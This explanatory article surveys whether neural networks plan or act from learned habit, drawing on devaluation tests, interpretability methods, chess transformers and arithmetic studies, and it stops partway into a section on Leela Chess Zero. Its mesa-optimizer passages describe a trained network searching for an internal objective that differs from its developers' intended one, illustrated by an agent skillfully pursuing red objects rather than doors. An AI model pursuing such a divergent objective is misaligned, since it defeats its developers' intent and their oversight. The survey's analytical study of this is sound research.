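# How much of a neural network's behavior comes from planning and how much from learned habit

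## What planning and habit mean in a neural network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the outputs score well on some measure. Networks built this way play chess, control robots and write text, and usually nobody specified how they should reach their answers. A network that picks a good chess move may have worked out where the move leads, or it may have learned in training to respond to positions of that kind with that move. Researchers in machine learning and AI safety disagree about how much planning and how much habit goes on inside current systems, partly because the words are used loosely.

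A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. The input goes through a fixed series of layers, so an easy input takes as many steps as a hard one. A chess network can go from a board position to a move in a single forward pass, while a language model needs one pass for every word or piece of a word it writes. The intermediate numbers that pass from one layer to the next are called the network's activations, or internal activity. Any planning inside a forward pass has to happen in these activations.

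A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding good policies through reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the setting as a loop in which an agent passes its current state to its policy, the policy returns an action, and the environment responds with a new observation. The aim is to find a policy that maximizes the expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward.

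### Planning, look-ahead and search

Planning means generating possible future actions, predicting their consequences and choosing an action based on those predictions. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) defines planning in people in nearly the same way, as mentally simulating the outcomes of different courses of action and selecting the one with the highest expected value.

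Applying this to a network takes some care, because a simulation inside a network is not visible from outside. Earlier work in reinforcement learning avoided the problem by requiring an explicit world model, a component that predicts which state follows from a given action and that a planning algorithm consults. Researchers call agents with such a component model-based and agents without one model-free. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) dropped this requirement in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* because they wanted to ask whether a model-free agent could plan. On their account, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence, however it makes the predictions. This definition excludes a network that represents its own next five moves without evaluating them, since it has only forecast its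 own behavior, and a network that evaluates plans with no effect on what it does.

Look-ahead means representing future moves along at least one line of play and using them to choose the present move. Search is look-ahead that generates several possible futures and compares them. A chess player who sees that a check drives the king into the corner, where mate follows, is looking ahead. If the player works through the replies to three candidate moves and keeps the best move, that is search. The computation needed to search every sequence grows quickly with depth, because *K* options at each of *N* steps give *K* to the power *N* sequences. With 30 legal moves at each step, four steps give 810,000. Practical methods therefore explore only some of the sequences. Monte Carlo tree search, for example, runs a limited number of simulated continuations, mostly of moves that have done well so far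 or have hardly been tried.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes decision-time planning, in which an agent uses a model to improve its next action, from background planning, in which it uses a model to improve itself while it is not interacting with the environment. An agent can therefore do a great deal of background planning during training and later act without planning at all. Only decision-time planning counts as planning in the sense defined above.

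### Two places to put the optimization

A habit is a response that a network learned in training and produces without first working out the consequences. The technical counterpart is an amortized policy, a mapping from situations to actions that is learned in advance, so the computation needed to find good actions happens during training. The word "amortized" comes from accounting, where a business spreads a large initial cost over many later uses. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes the general method as learning to predict the solutions to similar problems that come up repeatedly. Predicting solutions this way can be many orders of magnitude faster than solving each problem from scratch.

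Two formulas make the contrast exact. Murphy gives a standard form of decision-time planning:

$$(a_0^{*},\dots,a_d^{*})=\arg\max_{a_0,\dots,a_d}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(s_0,a_0)+R(s_1,a_1)+\cdots+R(s_d,a_d)+\hat V(s_{d+1})\big]$$

Here *s* is a state, *a* is an action, *R* is the reward and *d* is the number of steps the agent plans ahead. The subscripts count steps from the present, which is step 0. The expectation is taken over the states that the agent's model predicts, and V̂ estimates the return after the planned steps. The agent finds the sequence of actions with the highest predicted return, carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again.

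An amortized policy comes from a different maximization:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\left[V_{\pi_\theta}(s_0)\right],\qquad a=\pi_{\theta^{*}}(s)$$

The symbol θ stands for the network's weights, and π_θ for the policy they produce. Training searches for weights whose policy earns a high return on average over starting states. After training, the network takes in a state and outputs an action. The planning formula maximizes over actions again at every decision, whereas the policy formula maximizes over weights during training, before the network acts. Writers on AI safety make much the same distinction between direct and amortized optimization.

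Planning can do worse than a learned policy. The planning formula above commits to a whole sequence of moves without waiting to see which states come up, and Murphy gives a small example where this lowers the return. Going down gives a certain return of 20. Going up leads with equal probability to one of two states. In one, a second move up gives 30 and a move down gives nothing, and in the other these returns are reversed. Every fixed sequence that begins with up has an expected return of 15, so the planner goes down. An agent that took into account that it would see the state before its second move would go up and get 30 every time. An amortized policy could learn this behavior with enough training.

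Many systems use both methods. The estimate V̂ in the planning formula is usually learned and stored. In AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, a network supplies a policy that guides the tree search toward promising moves and a value that lets the search stop before the end of the game. Training then adjusts the network to reproduce the search's move preferences, so the results of planning become stored responses. The network can still give a move with the search switched off, and by design that move comes from an amortized policy. But training that rewards good moves might have led the network to carry out something like the planning formula within its own layers, so the design does not settle what the network does internally.

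### The reward-devaluation test

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before large neural networks existed. A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects and wants the food, or because past food has strengthened the habit of pressing. During ordinary training, the rat's behavior looks the same in both cases. Psychologists can distinguish them by making the food worthless to the rat away from the lever, then testing whether it keeps pressing.

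Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and also gave them a second type that did not depend on pressing. They then conditioned an aversion to the earned food in the experimental group and to the free food in the control group. When the lever was available again, the experimental group pressed less than the control group. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so the difference in pressing was evidence of goal-directed action. The rats had connected pressing with a particular food, and they pressed less once they no longer wanted it.

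The lever delivers nothing during the test, a condition psychologists call extinction. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, explains that this way, pressing never brings the rat the spoiled food. If it did, a rat acting only from habit could also learn from the bad experience and press less. Without the food, only an animal that combines two separately learned facts (pressing gives this food, and this food is now bad) has a reason to press less. Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill beforehand. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, a recent study that used 45 minutes of free feeding, found that mice with limited training pressed less for the flavor they had just eaten freely.

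Further training can turn the same action into a habit, and the rat then keeps pressing the lever for food it would refuse to eat. Repetition alone does not determine whether a habit forms. In experiments from Bouton's laboratory, rats that could earn food only during a 30-second tone remained goal-directed after roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, although about 360 can be enough to create a habit when food is available throughout a session. A habit did form with the short tone once every tone brought at least one reward. Habits are even harder to induce in people in the laboratory. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to do so through repetition.

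A two-armed maze shows what the test detects. The left arm gives a reward of 10 and the right arm gives 5, and after some training both a planner and an agent with a habit turn left. The left reward then drops to 0. The experimenter places both agents at the far end of the left arm, so they learn of the change without making the turn. The planner has stored where each turn leads and what reward each end gives. Back at the fork, it predicts 0 for left and 5 for right, so it turns right on the first trial.

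The other agent has stored only the values it learned earlier, say 10 for turning left and 5 for turning right. Nothing that happened at the far end changed those values, so it goes left. The stored value changes only after the agent makes the trip and finds nothing. A common learning rule shifts the value by a fixed fraction of the error on each trip. If the fraction is a tenth, the value of turning left falls from 10 to 9, then to 8.1, and drops below 5 after the seventh unrewarded trip, at which point the agent switches to the right arm.

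The devaluation test is harder to apply to neural networks because most have fixed weights after training, whereas rats keep learning. A stored response in such a network never fades by itself. A planner with fixed weights can react to a changed reward only if information about the change reaches it through its input or through activity carried over from earlier steps. Any devaluation test on a trained network therefore has to include that information in what the network receives, but a network can learn a stored response to such information during training.

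### Three hard cases

Suppose a network receives the maze's payoffs as part of its input. After training on thousands of mazes with random payoffs, it learns to turn toward the larger number. When the left payoff changes from 10 to 0, it switches at once. It passes the devaluation test by comparing two numbers, without representing future actions or predicting consequences. By the definitions above, this is an amortized policy and its response is a habit, even though the response tracks the goal. "Habit" has a broader meaning here than in animal psychology, where a habit is identified by its persistence after devaluation. When a policy takes its goal as an input, passing the test is evidence that it was trained on many goals, and it may or may not also plan.

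It seems reasonable to reply that two arms are too easy, and that a policy able to reach many goals over many steps must contain something more. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result of this kind. They consider agents that receive goals made of up to *n* subgoals in sequence, in a finite environment that the agent can fully observe, and that succeed at least a fraction 1 − δ as often as the best possible agent. From the choices of any such agent one can reconstruct the probability *P* that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

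$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The reconstruction gives the agent goals that it can meet through either of two incompatible subgoals. The agent's first action shows which subgoal it is pursuing and, because the agent is competent, which one is more likely to succeed. Enough of these choices give a close estimate of the probability. For an agent with no shortfall (δ = 0), goals of 51 steps and a true probability of one half, the estimate is off by at most 0.1. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent is optimal only at goals it must reach with its very next step, its choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

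The theorem concerns what a policy encodes and, as Richens and colleagues state, does not show that the agent uses the encoded model to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every state and goal would satisfy the theorem without any planning. Training is unlikely to produce such a table when there are many goals, because a compact procedure would take up far less room. This is a reason to look for planning in general-purpose agents, but it does not establish that they plan.

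A network that has memorized a sequence of moves may represent a future move without looking ahead. In one well-known chess pattern, a player sacrifices the queen next to the enemy king, a rook has to capture it, and a knight then delivers mate because the king's own pieces block every way out. A network could store the whole pattern as a unit. On recognizing it, the network would play the queen move, and its internal activity might well contain the knight move too, because the two always occurred together in training. This is not look-ahead, because the knight move played no part in choosing the queen move. If the network instead chooses the queen move because the knight move works, it is looking ahead, even if it recalled the line from memory.

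Changing the position can help distinguish planning from habit. Suppose an enemy bishop now guards the knight's square, so that the sacrifice loses a queen for nothing, but the rest of the pattern stays in place. A network that only recognizes the pattern will still give up the queen, while one that checks the line will not. In practice the distinction is blurry, because a network can also store the exception ("unless a bishop guards that square") during training. Within the range of positions that training covered, a network with enough stored exceptions starts to behave as if it were calculating, so positions far from that range give better evidence.

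The successor representation sits most awkwardly between the two categories. Peter Dayan introduced it in 1993, and Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, set out its theory and its uses. An agent with a successor representation stores, for each state, how often it expects to visit every other state if it continues with its current policy:

$$M(x,y)=\sum_{k\ge 1}\gamma^{k-1}\,\Pr(s_k=y\mid s_0=x),\qquad V(x)=\sum_{y}M(x,y)\,R(y)$$

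Here *x* is the agent's current state, *y* is a state it may visit later, and Pr is the probability of being in *y* after *k* steps under the current policy. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later visits count for less. The agent keeps rewards in a list *R*, separate from the table *M*, and computes a value by multiplying entries of *M* by the matching rewards and adding the products. In the maze, *M* records that turning left leads to the left end and turning right leads to the right end. When the reward for the left end in *R* changes from 10 to 0, the computed value of turning left changes with it, and the agent switches arms immediately, without simulating anything.

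The stored predictions become wrong when the layout changes. Carvalho and colleagues describe an experiment by Momennejad and colleagues (2017) that used this fact. People learned two chains of states. One led from state 1 through state 3 to $10 at state 5, and the other led from state 2 through state 4 to $1 at state 6. In a second phase, participants started at states 3 and 4. Some found the rewards swapped, and others found the links swapped, so that state 3 now led to state 6 and state 4 to state 5. Either change made state 2 the better place to start. A planner would choose correctly in both conditions. An agent with stored values would choose wrongly in both, because it never revisited the starting states. An agent with a successor representation would choose correctly only when the rewards had moved. The participants adjusted in both conditions, but significantly better when the rewards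 had moved, and the experimenters concluded that people combine planning with stored predictions.

By the definitions above, the successor representation is closer to an amortized policy than to planning. The agent weighs consequences when it acts, but it worked them out earlier, under the policy it was following then, and it forms no sequence of future actions. More importantly for evidence about networks, a test can distinguish this agent from a planner by changing which states lead to which, but not by changing rewards alone. Other behavioral tests have similar gaps. Kuperwajs and colleagues note that in the two-step task, a widely used experiment on human choice, sophisticated model-free learning may produce choices that look like planning.

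### Looking inside the network

Since different mechanisms can produce the same behavior, researchers also examine the activations directly. Four methods recur in this work.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity, such as the square a chess network will move to two turns later. If the probe is accurate on new inputs, the activity contains the information, but the network may not use it. Richens and colleagues point out that such methods can also leave it unclear whether the knowledge lies in the agent, in the probe or in the two together. Bush and colleagues addressed this problem in their study of an agent that solves a box-pushing puzzle. They kept their probes small and linear, and trained a second set on the raw puzzle board for comparison. The probes that read the agent's activity did far better. A probe that fails proves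 little, because the network may encode the information in a form the probe cannot read.

Activation patching replaces part of a network's activity during one input with the activity from another input. If the output then moves toward what the other input would have produced, the output depends on what that part carries. Unlike a probe, patching gives evidence that the network uses the information, and it also shows where in the network the dependence lies. It does not identify which piece of information made the difference, because the patch carries over everything that differs between the two inputs. Experimenters therefore look for pairs that are as similar as possible, such as two chess positions that differ by one pawn. Even a clean result does not show whether the network calculated the patched information or recalled it.

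Ablation removes a component, or sets its activity to zero, and measures what the network can no longer do. If this ruins long combinations but leaves simple captures intact, the component probably contributes something specific to the combinations. However, some of the damage can come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information, because later layers may never have received a zero there during training. Replacing the component's activity with its average reduces this problem. If ablation has no effect, the component may still matter in normal operation, since another part of the network can sometimes do the same job.

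Steering adds a chosen direction to a network's internal activity to push its behavior one way. Bush and colleagues used directions from their probes to write a different plan into the agent's activity, and found that they could get the agent to form and carry out the new plan. Of the four methods, steering comes closest to testing whether a represented plan decides the action. However, it shows only that the representation can control behavior under a push, which may be stronger than anything that occurs in normal operation. A direction that simply meant "go left now" would also steer an agent as well as a plan would. Experimenters can guard against this by altering only the later part of a plan and checking whether the first move changes to suit it.

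## Three views of what training produces

Researchers disagree about what these methods should find inside a capable network. Some expect search, because it is an efficient way to do well on many different problems. Others expect a very large set of learned responses that only looks like search from outside. A third group expects both in the same network, with the one that determines the output depending on the situation. Much of the debate predates evidence from inside strong networks, so a good deal of it is about what training ought to favor.

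### Training finds search

The best-known case for search comes from AI safety. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the network. The researchers worried that this objective might differ from the one the developers trained for. The definition depends on how the network works, not on its results. A bottle cap, for example, reliably keeps water in a bottle because a person designed it to, but it doesn't search for anything.

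The argument starts from the idea that good performance requires a minimum amount of selection, which means ruling out bad policies. Each halving of the set of remaining policies counts as one bit. Training can do this selection in advance by tuning the network's responses, or the network can do it when it acts, by comparing possible actions.

The first premise is that tasks vary. Suppose an environment has *N* instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has *P* bits to spend, and producing a network that can do *x* bits of its own selection costs *f*(*x*) of them. Training has to spread the rest over all *N* instances, while the network can direct its *x* bits at whichever instance it faces. The total selection per instance is highest at

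$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\;\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

Suppose, for illustration, that *P* is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*². With 10 instances, the best network does 5 bits of selection itself on each instance, and stored tuning supplies another 997.5. With 100 instances, it does 50 bits itself and stored tuning supplies 75. With 200 instances, all of *P* goes into the ability to search, leaving none for stored responses.

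The second premise is that training favors compact solutions, partly because a network of limited size can't store a separate answer for every situation. A general procedure for finding paths takes much less space than a list of every turn in a long maze. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that strong enough pressure toward short descriptions could produce a solver for all mazes even if training contained only one. The third premise is that search generalizes better, because a network that searches can choose well in a new situation immediately, while a stored response improves only when further training changes the weights.

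"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) argues that training won't always produce search. Simple rules are enough for perfect tic-tac-toe, and the paper suggests that "a network of highly-tuned heuristics" was the better arrangement for many networks of the time, because developers used far more computation to train a network than to run it. But it also argues that if a plain network ever learned to play chess well, it would plausibly have to carry out something like a tree search internally.

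Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, extended the argument and answered the common complaint that search would be hopelessly slow because it generates whole plans and throws away the bad ones. Wentworth defines general-purpose search more broadly, as a process that takes a problem or goal from a wide range and returns a plan that solves it. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store, for example, notices that time is the tightest constraint, finds a free hour in the calendar, and then picks a store near wherever they will be, without listing possible trips. Setting most constraints aside leaves an easy problem whose solution guides the full one. In a maze, ignoring the walls leaves the straight-line distance to the exit, which suggests which passage to try first. Because this method works on many problems, a network would not need new rules of thumb for every goal.

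Search also breaks a problem into smaller ones of the same kind. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle can pass through Sacramento, and getting to Sacramento is itself a route-finding problem. One procedure that accepts any start and end point can solve them all. Wentworth therefore expects varied training to favor a reusable search procedure that takes its goal as an input. One alignment proposal would use this property by changing the goal. In the comments, Thane Ruthenis added that agents in the real world often face situations they could not have memorized responses to, and that this directly favors generality when failure is fatal.

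Wentworth's definition may be too broad. Another commenter, Oliver Sourbut, noted that it seems to cover the standard formula for fitting a line to data, which takes in a problem and returns the best answer without comparing alternatives. A network that meets the definition could therefore still be an amortized policy with the goal as one of its inputs.

The argument also assumes that each instance needs a completely different policy, which is true of few environments. Chess positions share pieces, rules and patterns, so one stored rule can serve millions of them, and training does not have to be divided by the number of positions. Variety therefore favors search only to the extent that the instances have little in common. Hubinger and colleagues call their formula a toy model with questionable assumptions.

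The premise about compact solutions is the most disputed. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, objects that a short program can take a very long time to run. Human programmers prefer short programs because their own time is limited. Gradient descent, the method that gradually adjusts a network's weights, works within a fixed amount of computation, which Vendrov puts at no more than about 50 sequential steps. Any computation used to compare candidates is unavailable for improving the direct response. Vendrov thought the outcome might well be "a diffuse bundle of heuristics", except perhaps on tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes.

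Wentworth argued that compact solutions leave more weights free to vary, so they occupy more of the space of possible networks and training is more likely to find one. Vendrov answered that developers should then be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but that in practice performance dropped dramatically beyond a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that the spare capacity did not have to be in individual weights that someone could delete. The exchange did not settle the matter, but Vendrov conceded that general methods for generating rules of thumb were a strong reason to expect inner search. Vendrov thought that breaking problems into subproblems strengthened the case for inner search only in recurrent networks, which run the same layers repeatedly.

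Even a useful procedure may be hard to learn through training. Gradient descent needs a path of gradual improvements, but a search algorithm may not help until much of it is in place. The fixed depth of a forward pass also limits how many sequential steps a search within it can take.

Depth limits how far a network can look ahead, but a few more layers can extend that distance greatly. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) covers transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that search for a path through a graph (a set of points joined by one-way links). It proves that a transformer with *k* layers, for *k* of 3 or more, can look ahead 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps. Eight layers allow 33 steps, and sixteen allow 8,193. Each added layer roughly doubles the distance because it can join two stretches that earlier layers have already worked out. The proof constructs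 suitable weights and assumes that the input includes the whole graph. The result applies only loosely to chess, because a chess network does not receive the tree of future positions as input and an opponent chooses every other move.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports that small transformers can learn to search a graph when trained on suitable examples, with each layer extending the set of points known to be reachable from each point. Larger graphs made the task harder to learn, and adding parameters did not help.

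*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested models under harsher conditions. Each problem was a graph with several branches of equal length leading out from a center. Given the far end of one branch, the model had to name the first point on that branch in a single forward pass. During training it saw problems of only one length and received no help with intermediate steps. A small eight-layer transformer learned to solve three-step branches but failed at four steps, and adding layers did not help. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after further training on the task. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, reached seven from examples in the prompt with its written reasoning switched off. A model passed if it did detectably better than chance, so these figures are generous.

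In the same study, models that could write out their steps solved branches of 20 after only 20 training updates. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers, trained on a mixture of short and long problems, managed at least 15 steps in one pass. The main obstacle was therefore getting training to discover the method, not the number of layers. This weakens the expectation that training will find deep search unaided within a single pass. Training could still produce look-ahead of several moves, or deep search in networks that can compute for longer. At least one small recurrent network, which plays the puzzle game Sokoban, seems to fit the original definition of a mesa-optimizer, and Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues present it as a concrete example in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*.

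### Training stores answers

Supporters of the storage view can point to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024), which tested how much of a chess search program's skill a network could absorb if it had no search program to help it during play. The network learned from Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, which examines many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers extracted about 530 million positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position, estimating the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken about 8,864 days without parallel processing.

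They trained transformers to predict these estimates. The largest had 270 million parameters in 16 layers. Given a position and a candidate move, it predicted which of 128 equal ranges the winning chance fell into. A simple program ran the network once for each legal move, usually about 30 times, and played the move with the highest predicted chance. Nothing outside the network calculated the opponent's reply or anything later.

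The network reached a blitz (fast game) rating of 2895 against human players on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues described as grandmaster level. They also tested it on 10,000 puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if the network found every move of the solution. The table compares the network with Stockfish and with versions of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. The table's ratings come from a tournament among the programs. On this scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 76% of the available points on average.

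| Player | Search program during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds for each legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

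The transformer almost matched AlphaZero with search on the puzzles. It could not have memorized them, because only 1.33% of their starting positions occurred in the training data. Size mattered a good deal, and a version with 9 million parameters solved 88.9%. Comparisons between the programs are rough because they differ in their training and in the information they receive about the game. But within each of the two older systems, search had a large effect, raising AlphaZero 478 points above its value network and Leela 440 points above its own. These networks had therefore not learned everything that search could add.

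In won positions, the transformer sometimes wandered between different ways of winning without finishing the game, because many winning moves fell into the top range of its predictions. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them had a winning chance above 99%. A player following a plan would not need this help, although the training data partly caused the problem, since every forced checkmate had a score of 100% however many moves it took.

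*Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search* questioned the grandmaster claim, pointing out that the network's Lichess rating against humans rested on about 150 games against people who had chosen to challenge a bot. Its rating against other bots was only 2299. A grandmaster needs a rating of 2500 from FIDE, the international chess federation, and the critic guessed that Lichess ratings run 200 to 300 points higher than FIDE ratings. One of the researchers replied that the network had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and had lost only 2 of 365 games against humans, and the critic accepted this. But a commenter noted that a player without search gains nothing from more time, so a result in blitz does not carry over to slow games, where human opponents have time to calculate.

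Leela's developers disputed the transformer's standing for a different reason. *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network from DeepMind?* (Lc0, 2024) reports that the latest Leela networks, also without search, did clearly better than the 270-million-parameter transformer on 1,000 difficult puzzles. This makes the transformer less exceptional, but it strengthens the broader finding that a network can play very well without a search program.

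Arithmetic is another test of whether training finds compact procedures, because addition has a short exact method that children learn at school. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how four language models answer problems such as 226 − 68. Using activation patching, they found a set of components in Llama3-8B that accounts for 96% of the model's performance on such problems. In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough. A neuron here is a single number in a layer's activity. One neuron became active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. Each neuron acts as a rule that adds a little support to many possible answers, and the correct answer, 158, receives the most.

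Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this kind. When they disabled all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%. In a model with saved copies from different stages of training, the rules built up gradually and accounted for most of the model's accuracy from early on. The researchers concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a proper algorithm or plain memorization.

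This counts against the idea that training reliably finds the compact solution when one exists. However, the models received numbers up to a certain size as single units, without the separate digits that the school method needs. A model that receives one digit at a time might learn something closer to an algorithm. Arithmetic also involves no future actions, so the study provides no direct evidence about planning.

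The chess result is ambiguous in a deeper way, because a network that learns to copy a searcher may learn to search, even though Ruoss and colleagues removed the search program from outside the network. The training data had about 57 estimates for every parameter, so the network had to find regularities that hold across positions. Some of these could be static, such as the danger of an exposed king, while others could be short calculations. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that a transformer may learn to spread the repeated steps of a search across its layers. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that a plain network that plays chess well must have learned something like tree search. If that is true, the same experiment supports the search view.

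In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that copies a planner almost perfectly. They preferred to judge planning by behavior. If planning is defined by mechanism, copying a planner is not enough to count as planning. Playing strength cannot show which mechanism a network uses, but later work found signs of learned look-ahead inside Leela Chess Zero's network.

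### Both in one network

Designed systems such as AlphaZero already combine search with stored responses. Wentworth expects a good search procedure to store and reuse solutions to common subproblems. In the comment thread *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?*, Vendrov, the main critic of inner search, agreed that search is a matter of degree, depending on how far a program lists possible actions and evaluates their consequences.

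The mixed view says that the balance between planning and habit also shifts from one input to the next. A familiar chess position with an obvious recapture needs no calculation, while an unusual one with a long forced line may have no stored answer that works. A small change in a task can matter too. In the branching graphs of Xu and colleagues, when each branch has only two points, a model can match a pattern by naming the point next to the target. With three points this shortcut fails, and the model has to trace the branch back. Their small transformer first learned to name any neighbor of the center, which does no better than guessing among the branches. It went on to learn the full method only in successful runs.

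There is also a theoretical reason to expect a mixture. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified transformer that has to decide whether two points in a graph are connected. The researchers proved that *L* layers can solve this without error as long as the shortest path between any two connected points is at most 3^*L* steps (27 for three layers). Training graphs within this limit push the network toward the exact algorithm, while graphs beyond it push the network toward a crude rule based on how many links each point has. When the researchers kept the training data within the limit, the networks learned the algorithm. Ordinary training data for chess or language surely contain problems on both sides of whatever limit applies, so training on them may well produce both kinds of response in the same weights.

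The weakness of the mixed view is that it fits almost any result, such as evidence of search in one position and of habit in another. To make a definite prediction, its supporters have to state in advance which situations lead a network to search. Plausible candidates are positions far from the training data and problems where the obvious move fails for a reason that only appears several steps later.

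### What each view predicts

Four kinds of test can separate the views, at least in principle.

| Test | Search | Stored answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the network more computation before it acts | Better choices, especially on hard problems | Little or no gain | Gains where stored responses fail |
| Present unfamiliar cases under the same rules | Performance mostly holds | Performance falls with distance from the training data | Performance falls less where search can take over |
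| Alter a future state represented in the network | The present action changes to suit | The present action stays the same | The action changes in some situations only |
| Give the network a new goal | It pursues the new goal competently at once | Old responses persist unless training covered many goals | It adjusts in part |

The test of extra computation comes from Guez and colleagues, who counted benefiting from it among the behavioral signs of planning, along with generalization and learning from little data. When they gave a Sokoban agent extra steps before its first move, it solved considerably more puzzles. This gain shows that the network improves its answer by repeated computation, but the repetition might serve a purpose other than planning, such as reading the board more accurately.

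A network without recurrence cannot take additional steps, so the closest substitute is comparing networks with different numbers of layers. Ruoss and colleagues did this with small chess networks, keeping the number of parameters constant. The networks solved 54.7% of the puzzles with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16, and 79.5% with 32. Some of the skill needs several steps in sequence, but the results show no sign of a search that keeps getting deeper as layers are added.

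Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained another 270-million-parameter network to imitate Stockfish's choice of move, then tested it on unfamiliar positions. In Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, more than 99% of its moves were legal. But in a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it dropped from third place in standard chess to fifth in Chess960. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal, but it found one of Stockfish's ten best moves only 13.8% of the time.

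The network seems to have learned the rules in a much more general form than its strategy, as the storage view predicts. Yet its Lichess rating was nearly the same in standard chess (1550) and Chess960 (1571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also lose the benefit of memorized openings in Chess960, whereas Stockfish searches as it did before. A drop in performance is also weaker evidence against search than it seems, because a search that relies on learned estimates of who is winning will perform worse when those estimates are wrong.

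The causal test is whether changing the future moves a network represents also changes its present choice. If an experimenter makes a represented line of play end badly without changing the current position, the network should choose a different move under the search view and the same move under the storage view. This is the most direct of the four tests and also the hardest to carry out, because the experimenter must first find where the network represents the future.

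Changing the goal after training is a form of the devaluation test. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. Later the doors are blue, and there are red objects that are not doors. An agent that searches might head efficiently for the blue doors or, if it has learned the wrong objective, for the red objects. An agent that relies on stored turns might get lost and reach neither. Skillful pursuit of the wrong objective would therefore be some evidence of search, although in an easy maze a policy that had only learned to approach anything red could behave the same way.

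Mészáros and colleagues also tested their chess network on a variant with a different goal. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The network came last in the tournament, although it won 76 of its 250 games as Black. Its input didn't include the new goal, so a planner still looking for checkmate would have played badly too. A fairer test would include the goal in the input and use goals that the network never had in training.

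## Does a chess network calculate or recognize patterns?

Most research looking for future moves inside a chess network uses Leela Chess Zero, or Leela for short. Researchers switch off its tree search and study only the network, which chooses each move in a single forward pass.

### One network and one puzzle

Leela's network is a transformer. Transformer language models process a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Leela's network instead processes the 64 squares of the board, and keeps a separate list of 768 numbers for each square. The lists pass through 15 layers. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which carry information between squares, and the position on the board affects which squares exchange information. The network has about 109 million parameters.

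The network outputs a probability for every legal move and an estimate of the chances of winning, drawing and losing. The score for a move depends only on the final activity on two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, guessed that earlier layers might similarly represent future moves on the squares those moves involve. If so, experimenters would know which squares to examine for signs of those moves.

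The network learned to imitate the results of searches that an earlier version of Leela had run. A bot that uses a slightly smaller Leela network without search has reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess.

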